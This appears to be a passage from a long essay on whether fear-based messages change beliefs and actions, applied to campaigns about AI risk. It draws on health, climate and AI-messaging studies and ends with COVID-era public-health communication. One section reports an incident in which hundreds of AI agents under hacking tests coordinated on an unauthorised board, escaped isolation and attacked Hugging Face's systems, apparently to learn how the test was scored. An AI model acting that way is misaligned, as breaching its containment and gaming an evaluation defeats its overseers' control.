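Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a less favourable conclusion using much stricter rules for including studies. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They advise using threatening messages only if a pilot study has shown that the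 campaign raises efficacy.

The two sides disagree largely about which evidence to count. Peters and colleagues have the better design for testing Witte's model, but they have only six studies, so one unusual result could change the average. Tannenbaum and colleagues have far more data, but much of it concerns attitudes and intentions, and people often fail to do what they intend.

They also measured efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, not whether the audience felt able to act. A student who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus may already know where to get the vaccine. The effect of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement therefore doesn't show that fear works on people who feel helpless.

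Bigsby and Albarracín come closer to testing that. They separated messages that didn't mention efficacy from those that cast doubt on it, such as a warning that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a small positive effect (0.23, from 17 comparisons), which counts against the claim that fear without efficacy usually backfires. Messages that described the action as difficult had no clear effect (0.09, from ten comparisons).

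The argument resumed in 2018, when Kok, Peters and colleagues concluded in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals. According to a commentary, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, their main argument is that no convincing experiment shows that fear works on people with little confidence that they can change, and that smokers have little confidence that they can quit. White and Albarracín (2018) replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Health organisations also disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

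Researchers still seldom measure how fear appeals affect actual behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. That study compared flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

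Frightening messages can also make people fear the wrong thing. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show the danger of going unvaccinated, increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

On this evidence, a moderately frightening message with a believable remedy usually has a modest effect on what people think and intend, so it is wrong to claim that fear never works or that it reliably backfires. The evidence that such a message changes what people do is weaker, and weakest for people who doubt that they can do anything.

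### Climate messages

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because no individual can prevent either one. The two reviews of fear appeals contain few studies of environmental messages, and their estimates of the effect differ. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, while Bigsby and Albarracín found 0.06 for messages about the environment. This may be partly because only the first figure includes attitudes.

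In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team published a much larger test, of eleven short interventions on almost 60,000 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented the facts about climate change in a "doom and gloom" style designed to provoke negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention.

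Other interventions did better on belief and on support for policy. An exercise that made climate change feel closer to people's own lives raised belief in it the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6%. To measure effortful action, the researchers let participants do a tedious task that earned money to plant trees. None of the eleven interventions made people do more of it, and several made them do less, perhaps because the exercise had already used up their patience. The benefits were largely limited to people who were not already sceptical about climate change.

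An AI campaign that judged its messages by how often people shared them would probably choose the gloomiest. But sharing a post takes only a second, so the campaign wouldn't learn whether anyone who shared it would also write to a politician or accept a higher price for a product.

A more recent experiment tested whether a vivid personal story can succeed where facts fail. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly gave American parents one of three descriptions of life in 2050: a factual report, a letter from a stranger living in that year, or a letter seemingly from their own child. An AI system wrote the letters, using the real child's name, age and location for the last group. Each description covered two futures, one with weak climate policies and one with strong ones.

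Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. The letter from the parent's own child did no better than the stranger's. Exploratory results suggest that the letters also made the good future seem less likely, which is worrying if people need to believe action can work.

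Each description included a hopeful future, so the study did not test fear alone. Its main analysis included only the 1,654 people who had read about both futures. Fewer of them were in the letter groups (515 and 480) than in the report group (659), so the people remaining in each group may have differed in other ways. A small effect on donations also remains possible. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a message that moves people emotionally will change their politics.

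The evidence also complicates the advice to make distant dangers feel close. Powdthavee and colleagues call research on psychological distance (how far away a problem seems in time, place, social terms or likelihood) highly inconsistent. They cite Van Valkengoed and others, who argue that most people already see climate change as real and immediate, and that those who see it as distant are not necessarily less willing to act. The letter exercise in the 63-country study worked better, but its participants wrote the letters themselves. Thinking through what to say to someone in the future may matter more than receiving a moving letter.

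### Quitting smoking and stopping an AI laboratory

A smoker who quits removes much of her own risk, whatever other smokers do. Nobody can reduce their risk from AI this way, because a person who gives up chatbots or moves somewhere remote is still exposed to anything a laboratory in California or Beijing builds. Any useful response has to go through governments or companies, so efficacy must be collective and political.

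The psychologist Albert Bandura, who developed the idea of self-efficacy, used the term "collective efficacy" for people's shared belief that their group can achieve something together. In a campaign for an AI law, Witte's two judgements become at least four:

| What people have to believe | Stopping smoking | Supporting an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| The action would reduce the danger | Quitting lowers the risk of cancer | Compulsory safety tests would catch dangerous systems |
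| The person can do their part | "I can quit, with help" | "I can write to my representative" |
| Enough other people will act | Not needed | "Many others are writing too" |
| Those in power will respond | Not needed | "Politicians will pass the law and companies will obey it" |

Self-efficacy is easy to establish here, since almost anyone can sign a petition. It is harder for people to believe that a signature leads to a law and that the law leads to safety. A campaigner who says only that signing takes 30 seconds is making the kind of statement that made no difference in Bigsby and Albarracín's review.

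People also have to accept that their own contribution will barely affect the result. Someone might think that compulsory tests would probably help and that a campaign of two million people could win them, but know that the campaign would do just as well with 1,999,999. Fear for their own life gives such a person little reason to join, because joining hardly makes them safer. They are more likely to join if they feel they ought to do their share or if people they know are taking part. Fear appeals about health seldom depend on such motives.

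Neither review compares actions that people can take alone with actions that need a government, and about 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health. So it is a guess that Witte's model applies to political action. The guess is reasonable partly because a letter or a vote is a one-off act, and fear appeals seem to work best for those. But passing a law can take years, and campaigners will need the same people to act again.

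If the model does apply, an American AI campaign would probably do more for people who are worried but inactive by offering a believable plan than by adding fear. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of adults were already concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the six studies that Peters and colleagues accepted, raising efficacy among people facing a high threat had a larger effect (0.71) than raising the threat for people who already felt able to act (0.31).

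### An AI message with and without efficacy

A campaign aimed at British voters might begin like this:

> Several companies are racing to build AI that is more intelligent than any human. Some leading scientists think it could kill everyone, and nobody yet knows how to control it reliably.

If the message stops there, it presents a severe threat but gives people nothing to do about it. One parliamentarian made this complaint during a briefing by García Martínez. Witte's model predicts that many listeners would look for a way to feel less afraid. They might decide that it sounds like science fiction, that clever people must be dealing with it, or that they would rather read about something else.

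The same message with efficacy would continue:

> The government could require these companies to submit their systems to independent safety tests. Tests would not remove the danger, but they could reveal a dangerous system before it did serious harm. More than 120 British parliamentarians have already called for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Please write to your MP and ask them to do the same. One letter won't change the law, but MPs have more reason to act when many constituents raise the same issue.

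The second part addresses each belief in the table by describing what the rule would achieve, showing that other people are acting, giving the reader something to do and explaining why politicians might respond. Its claims are also more modest than those of a typical health message, because nobody has data on whether safety tests prevent an AI catastrophe, while doctors have decades of data on what happens to people who stop smoking.

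That tempts campaigners to exaggerate the remedy. "Sign this petition and we will stop superintelligence" might produce more signatures, but a campaigner who said it without believing it would be lying about what the petition can do, just as others lie about the danger. Supporters who discovered that the petition had achieved nothing might also conclude that political action is pointless and be harder to recruit next time.

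Witte's model assumes that people who deny a danger are defending themselves against fear, and AI campaigners should be careful with that assumption. The model grew out of work on threats such as smoking and HIV, where the assumption is reasonable because researchers know that the danger is real. A person who says that AI is unlikely to cause extinction may be defending themselves against fear, or may have considered the forecast and found it weak. Campaigners could test this by giving some sceptics both parts of the message and others only the first. The second part offers no new evidence about how fast AI will improve or whether it will have the wrong aims, so if it made people less sceptical on those points, some of their scepticism was probably a defence against fear. If it didn't, campaigners would have less reason to dismiss their objections as denial.

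## What experiments show about AI risk messages

Researchers have tested some messages about AI itself, so campaigners need not rely only on studies of smoking, vaccination and climate change. The six most relevant studies vary widely in quality. One appeared in a major scientific journal, and the others are a master's dissertation, two preprints co-written by people who campaign on AI, and work by two research organisations. They also measured different outcomes, from how worried people became to whether they signed a petition.

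### Fearful and hopeful articles

In her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran the most direct test of fear-based messaging. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read no article, and the other three each read a different one. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only these risks, the hopeful one also described promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

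| What participants were asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| How high the risk from AI is, from 1 to 7 | The fearful article raised ratings most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| A federal agency to regulate AI, like the one that approves drugs | All three articles raised support, with no significant difference between them |
| A six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article raised support most |
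| Plans to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months | The fearful and hopeful articles both had small positive effects |

The fearful article made readers a third as likely as the control group to call the existential risk extremely low. It also raised the share who called the risk extremely high from 2% to 9%, or from about six people to about 27 if the groups were equal in size.

Readers found the fearful article less credible, which limited its effect on their view of the risk. The hopeful article produced the highest average support for regulation, though its lead was within the margin of error. Roniger's analysis suggests that readers of the hopeful article trusted it more and were more confident that regulation would work, which fits the health research on efficacy. So a campaigner who wants a pause has some reason to prefer the fearful article, but one who wants a regulator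 could apparently use the hopeful article without losing support.

"Apparently" is needed because the experiment could have missed a modest difference. With about 300 people in each group, a study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.23. Fear appeals in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues had an average effect of only 0.29, often compared with no message or a very mild one.

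Roniger also wrote all three articles and used only one for each emotional tone, so some other difference between them may explain the results. The hopeful article was more cheerful, but it also contained information about solutions that the fearful one left out. To separate the effect of tone from the effect of that information, a researcher would need an article that described the same solutions in a frightening tone.

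The study also leaves unclear whether fear itself persuaded readers. Participants who reported feeling more afraid while reading tended to see more risk and to support a pause. But Roniger could randomly assign only the articles, not the feelings. Readers who find the reasons convincing will often become afraid as a result, and the data would look much the same as if fear had convinced them. The study therefore shows that a frightening article can change opinions, but it is weak evidence that campaigners should rely on fear more than on reasons.

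Roniger asks readers to treat the findings with caution, admitting to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and struggling to choose the right statistics. The more outcomes a study measures, the more likely one of them will seem to show an effect by chance.

### Jobs, the environment and extinction

A campaigner must also choose which danger to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about different dangers using a method called maximum difference scaling. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of their 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is plenty of data for a ranking.

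Of the six themes, messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high scores, and forcing them to choose shows which they prefer. But a ranking cannot show whether any of the messages persuades people. Each question has to produce one winner and one loser, so some theme must come last even if every message works well. Suppose that messages about jobs, children and extinction raise the share of people who sign a petition by 12, 10 and 8 percentage points in one country, and change it by 2, 0 and −2 points in another. People in both countries could rank the three messages in the same order, although the extinction message would be useful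 in the first country and harmful in the second. Only a comparison with people who saw no message could distinguish the two cases.

People may also choose the message they already agree with. Someone who already worries about losing their job will probably find a sentence about job losses compelling, but it may not change their mind about anything. A sentence about extinction might seem less compelling to them and still change their view more, because they have thought less about extinction. People also find it hard to predict what would make them contact a politician.

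Each theme was tested with only three messages, so its result may depend on how they were worded. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," lowered the result for the mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked messages about mental health as best and worst about equally often. Results were most consistent across the messages about children, so that theme's result probably depends least on wording.

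Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, mental health or existential risk, even though an attack with such weapons could kill millions. This is also a reason not to conclude that people dislike hearing about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current worries about global security raised these messages' scores. That may be right, and it would fit the success of *The Day After*.

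Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, used a stronger design in a March 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults. It randomly assigned participants to read about different harms from AI and recorded their willingness to act. The results have circulated through summaries, including an online essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with more immediate harms. According to the essay, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of mobilisation, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

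The essay does not explain how Social Change Lab calculated the index. The top harm scored exactly 100, so the scale probably measures each harm against the most effective one. If the scale is proportional, extinction's score of 14 would mean that it had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm, not that 14% of readers were willing to act. If reading about the environment raised petition signing by 14 points, reading about extinction would have raised it by about two. If reading about the environment raised it by only three points, the difference between the best and worst topics would be too small to matter much.

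An earlier funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, probably describes the plan for this trial. Social Change Lab wanted to address a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern and rare action. It planned to compare eight groups and measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition. The index may therefore combine intentions with behaviour. If the trial kept to eight groups, each had about 430 people. Chance alone could then produce a gap of up to about six percentage points in petition signing between any two groups, so neighbouring topics in the ranking may not really differ.

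The British and American rankings differ on jobs, which came first in one and scored a middling 58 in the other. This is partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment, and a topic's rank depends on which others are tested. But extinction came last in both countries, even though the two studies used quite different methods. That is fairly good evidence that, before the summer of 2026, extinction was a poor topic for getting large numbers of people to act.

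The essay compares two real campaigns. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was cancelled. The campaigns differed in more than topic, however. Signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, and the residents faced a single local decision that they had a good chance of changing.

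### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics, including Kayser-Bril, object instead that talk of extinction makes harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim, often called the distraction hypothesis, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

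Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its effects on society today or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but, contrary to the hypothesis, did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as biased systems. Across the three experiments combined, respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

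This is the strongest result on AI risk messages, and it supports those who favor stating the risk plainly. A campaigner who mentions extinction need not expect the audience to stop caring about deepfakes. The result also counts against the idea that people dismiss extinction messages because reminders of death make them defensive. If most people had reacted that way, the headlines would not have increased their concern.

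Even so, the experiments test only whether messages about extinction distract individual readers, and participants could say they were worried about both kinds of harm without choosing between them. If a parliamentary committee has one afternoon for AI, any time it spends on superintelligence leaves less for biased hiring software. Newspapers have limited space and charities have limited budgets, so extinction could displace other subjects there even if individual readers still worry about them. Kayser-Bril's main example concerned Ursula von der Leyen and the drafting of a law, not the public. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is very different from seeing months of news coverage.

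The result is also consistent with the rankings, because people can become more worried about extinction when they read about it and still find a message about jobs more compelling.

### Executives and the Hugging Face break-in

Who gives a warning, and with what evidence, may matter as much as the topic. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the American research firm held in July and August, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

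The message began with problems people already knew about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, and went on to catastrophic risks and proposed rules. In the July round, the main argument for taking catastrophe seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it while running AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a recent incident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on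 an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. The firm had expected talking about familiar problems first to earn enough trust to introduce catastrophic ones, without needing a real example as well.

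The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Engagious's summary omits the number of participants and the dial readings, and focus groups are normally too small to represent a country. Engagious also changed more than one part of the message. The August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with a more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. No group heard the new message without the break-in, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the break-in.

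If the account of the break-in did persuade people, it is an example of a message that frightens people by giving them a reason to be afraid. The account supports parts of the full argument by showing that developers can fail to control what their systems do, and that agents can pursue a goal by means their makers did not authorise. It does not show that such a system could defeat every attempt to stop it, let alone cause extinction.

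How a campaigner tells the story matters too. Engagious summarises the story as a model "escaping its 'sandbox'" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacking others and engaging in deception. A listener might picture an ordinary office assistant turning on its users. That listener might be somewhat less afraid after learning that the agents were already taking part in a hacking test, but more afraid after learning that hundreds of them had coordinated. An honest account should include both facts. The August groups finished on the 20th, six days before METR published its investigation, so campaigners who use the story now should take account of METR's findings.

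Participants also brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films and television programmes. Engagious thinks these gave people a familiar point of reference, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger look like fiction. Perhaps a real incident changes how such films affect people. But in that case, some people may have imagined a film's ending without asking how likely it was.

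Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which matters more for policy than the break-in does. The proposals included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Campaigners might therefore do more good by explaining how the measures would work than by making people more afraid.

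The executives' failure with conservatives does not show that the messenger always matters. In an online experiment on AI's energy use (corresponding author Abel Brodeur, an economist), negative messages increased support for regulation by nearly the same amount whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. But neither is a public figure with a fortune invested in AI, and claims about energy use are easier to check than forecasts about superintelligence. ControlAI has also had good results quoting company heads to British politicians, though it quoted Nobel laureates alongside them.

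### An hour on the full argument

Most experiments give people a headline or a page of text. At Harvard in March 2026, an audience heard the argument for about an hour, including a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares and a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. Attendees answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives these results for the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched:

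| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the chance at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The rise in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Attendees chose from broad ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points. Of the 89 attendees, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate, and six lowered it.

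Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and eight kept theirs the same. Kestin had asked whether training AI on human writing might help it understand human values, and the paper suggests that experts were better able to appreciate such points. But only two experts changed their answers, so the result could easily be chance.

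The main weakness is that people chose to attend. Their median estimate before the event was 50%, while AI researchers gave 5% in answer to a very similar question in 2023. However, the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have pushed estimates up.

The survey had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the paper. The results show that an explanation that includes objections can persuade some interested newcomers, at least for an evening, but they cannot show how it would affect a typical voter.

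Wilson tried much shorter explanations on 100 people in the United States. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts, which covered experts' concerns, how AI can follow a goal too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% more supportive of federal regulation.

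These figures are much weaker evidence than they seem. Wilson did not measure people's views beforehand but asked them how the text had changed their views, so participants could easily guess what answer was wanted. Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives. There was no control group, and the differences between the texts were well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.18 for concern). Wilson also interprets a Cohen's *f* of 0.23 as a sign that reading had a moderate effect, but in this design *f* measures how much responses differed between the four texts, not the effect of reading any of them.

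The story about losing control raised concern the most on average, and the explanation of AI goals raised it the least. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an online summary of another study, also suggests that vivid stories about individual people can raise concern.

The pattern at Harvard may explain why Field found no clear change in the views of people with AI training after giving them a short passage to read. Such people have often met the arguments already, so a text that would teach a newcomer something may only remind experts why they disagree.

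### From changed opinions to signed petitions

A message that changes many opinions may still produce little action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared effects on opinions and actions in preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked to an AI chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot tried to persuade some of them to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and talked with the others about something non-political. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

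The persuasive conversations increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Conversations that gave many facts about the issue were among the best at increasing support for a petition. In the second experiment, they were the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign it, although they still raised signing by 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

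The other strategies included appealing to emotion, helping people plan exactly how they would act, and starting with a small commitment before asking for more. Planning raised signing by 21.2 points, and starting with a small commitment raised it by 20.6. The appeal to emotion ranked fourth at best, though all eight strategies worked and the differences between them were modest.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. This fits the suggestion from the health research that people who are worried about AI but inactive need help taking the next step more than they need another frightening fact.

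Campaigners cannot assume that the most persuasive message will also produce the most action, but these results don't show that opinions and action are unrelated. The reported correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second experiment. With so few conditions to compare, the true correlations could be much higher. A standard calculation gives ranges of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, respectively. The strategies in the second experiment also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any link harder to detect.

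None of the petitions was about AI risk. The participants were paid to keep talking, and a chatbot, unlike an advertisement, can answer objections. Signing a petition is also much easier than attending meetings for a year. Still, the experiments used far more people and a much better measure of behaviour than most research on AI messages.

### Topic, emotion, messenger and outcome

The studies mostly answer different questions about talk of extinction, which is why they seem to disagree about whether it works. The table separates the choices a campaigner can make from the goals they might have.

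| | Belief that AI is dangerous | Support for a policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topic** | Headlines about catastrophe increase concern about it (Hoes and Gilardi) | Focus groups backed specific rules whether or not they feared catastrophe (Engagious) | Extinction had the lowest score in the British trial |
| **Emotion** | The fearful article had the largest effect (Roniger) | Fear did best for a pause, with no clear advantage for a regulator (Roniger) | Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial |
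| **Messenger** | Executives failed to convince conservatives (Engagious) | Scientists and journalists did about equally well on energy use (Brodeur) | None of these studies tested this for AI risk |

In experiments, messages about extinction do worse than messages about other topics, but they usually increase concern compared with a neutral message or none. A campaigner with money for only one poster might sensibly choose a topic that more people will act on. If asked directly about extinction, though, the campaigner has no good reason to avoid the subject for fear of driving the audience away.

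The findings on fear and anger are harder to reconcile. In Roniger's experiment, fear was associated with support for a pause, and both fear and hope were associated with plans to learn more. In Social Change Lab's trial, only anger predicted action. One explanation is that people can be afraid without blaming anyone, while anger usually has a target, such as a company or a politician, and a petition gives people a way to confront it. But neither study assigned these emotions at random. People who already disliked AI companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign. This evidence doesn't justify replacing a strategy of frightening people with one of making them angry.

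People who believe in a danger don't always support a policy to address it. Roniger notes that Republicans saw higher risks from AI but supported regulation less. Frightening them further would not address a distrust of government. Proposing particular measures may be more useful, since conservatives in the Engagious groups accepted some of these even though they disliked "more regulation".

None of these experiments isolates the effect of making a message more frightening. That would require comparing two messages with the same claims, evidence and proposed action, one of them designed to be more frightening through its images, music or choice of story. Roniger came closest but also changed the content. So the research supports telling people about frightening possibilities much more than it supports presenting those possibilities in a more frightening way.

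### Results from before and after the summer of 2026

Most of this work is already out of date. Roniger copied questions from polls conducted in 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi published in April 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues did their fieldwork in October 2025, and the British trial and the Harvard event date from March 2026. Only the Engagious work came after the Hugging Face break-in, and its groups met before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September.

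Messages about extinction may do better now than they did in those rankings. Social Change Lab found that people were more willing to act on harms already happening, and an incident involving real AI agents makes loss of control seem less distant. Rankings can also change within weeks. During Social Change Lab's trial, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to create fake sexual images, and anger about children's safety rose sharply in participants' written answers the week the scandal peaked.

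Little of the newer British research tests risk messages experimentally. *UK Compass*, a 2026 study, combined focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults with real-time tests of five policy messages. It found that people's views of AI were largely protective and increasingly affected how they voted. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an online proposal, calls for a permanent organisation, like the British group Climate Outreach, to test messages and train trusted speakers.

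Polls taken after the September warnings can't show that the warnings caused the views people expressed. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern. In an Opinium poll described in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third said so. Most of those who changed their use had cut down rather than stopped. Of all respondents, 37% wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether.

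If those answers are accurate, the warnings changed behaviour as well as opinions. But people often misjudge why they changed a habit, and they are more likely to credit the news if polled during heavy coverage. Records of their chatbot use before and after the warnings would be better evidence. Cutting back on chatbots also does much less than writing to an MP to make companies test their systems.

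## The side effects of alarm and of reassurance

Experiments on AI messages measure what people think or sign soon after seeing one, so they reveal little about what happens months or years later. Listeners may stop trusting the speaker or respond to the danger in ways the speaker didn't want, and a very small number may turn to violence. All three have happened, though it is hard to tell how much the messages contributed.

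### Masks and herd immunity

On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public from the coronavirus, and that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. Eight days later Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said on *60 Minutes* that people had no reason to walk around in a mask. He said a mask might block a droplet but would not give the protection people imagined, and that a rush to buy masks could leave hospitals short. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reversed the advice, recommending cloth face coverings in public.

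In June a reporter asked Fauci why officials had not recommended masks sooner. He replied that masks had been very scarce and officials wanted to keep them for health workers. Critics took this as a confession. Kerrington Powell and Vinay Prasad used the episode as one of their main examples in *The Noble Lies of COVID-19*, a 2021 article for Slate.

One of Fauci's private emails suggests that he believed the advice, in which case it was not a noble lie. On 5 February 2020 he advised Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, not to wear a mask on a trip, telling her that the virus could pass through the material of a typical drugstore mask. He had no obvious reason to mislead her, since one traveller's mask made no difference to the national supply. Over the next two months, researchers found growing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. This gave everyone a new reason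 to wear a mask, because even a poor one might protect other people from the wearer.

Officials had also mentioned the shortage from the start, so Fauci was not revealing a hidden motive in June. Their mistake was to present weak evidence that masks worked as if it were good evidence that they didn't. In March, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out in The New York Times that people would notice the contradiction between calling masks useless to the public and calling them vital to health workers. Officials could have said they were unsure how much masks helped and that hospitals needed them first. They may have feared this would cause more hoarding, a more realistic worry than mass panic.

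Later research did not settle how wrong the original advice was. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, promoting surgical masks reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 11%. A 2023 Cochrane review that pooled mask trials found little or no clear benefit, though Cochrane's editor-in-chief called the results inconclusive.

The second case looks worse for Fauci. A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune that each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other, on average. If each would infect *R* others in a population without immunity, the share of people who must be immune is

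1 − 1/*R*.

The herd immunity threshold is 60% for an *R* of 2.5, 67% for an *R* of 3, 75% for an *R* of 4 and 80% for an *R* of 5. For much of 2020, Fauci said that 60–70% would be enough. Late in the year he began to say 70–75%, and in December he went as high as 85%.

He explained why in an interview with The New York Times that month. Part of the reason was new science, but he also said he had given the figure of 70–75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit." He believed the true figure was between 70% and 90%, but did not want to say 90% in case it discouraged people.

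Fauci's defenders can point out that nobody knew *R* precisely and that a more contagious variant had just appeared in Britain. Those are good reasons to revise an estimate, but a poll about vaccines is not, because it doesn't measure how contagious the virus is. His 70–75% was within the range he believed, so he did not clearly lie. He still misled people by quoting the bottom of the range without mentioning the top.

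An AI researcher could easily do the same. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 50%. She tells nervous ministers 5%, so that they don't dismiss her, and tells activists 50%, so that they turn up to the march. She can defend each number on its own, but a journalist who compares them will reasonably conclude that she chooses her numbers to suit the audience.

### What happened to trust

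In polls by the health research organisation KFF, the share of Republicans who trusted Fauci for reliable information about the virus fell from 77% in April 2020 to 48% in September. Trust in him rose slightly among Democrats, who had heard the same advice on masks, so the reversal of that advice can't alone explain the difference. More likely, Republicans followed President Trump, who had begun to criticise Fauci in public. The herd immunity interview came too late to have caused any of this fall.

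Trust in doctors and hospitals also fell, though they had nothing to do with either episode. Perlis and colleagues (2024) surveyed Americans repeatedly during the pandemic and found that the share reporting a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. The mask advice may have contributed, but so may school closures, vaccine mandates, partisan media and long waits for treatment.

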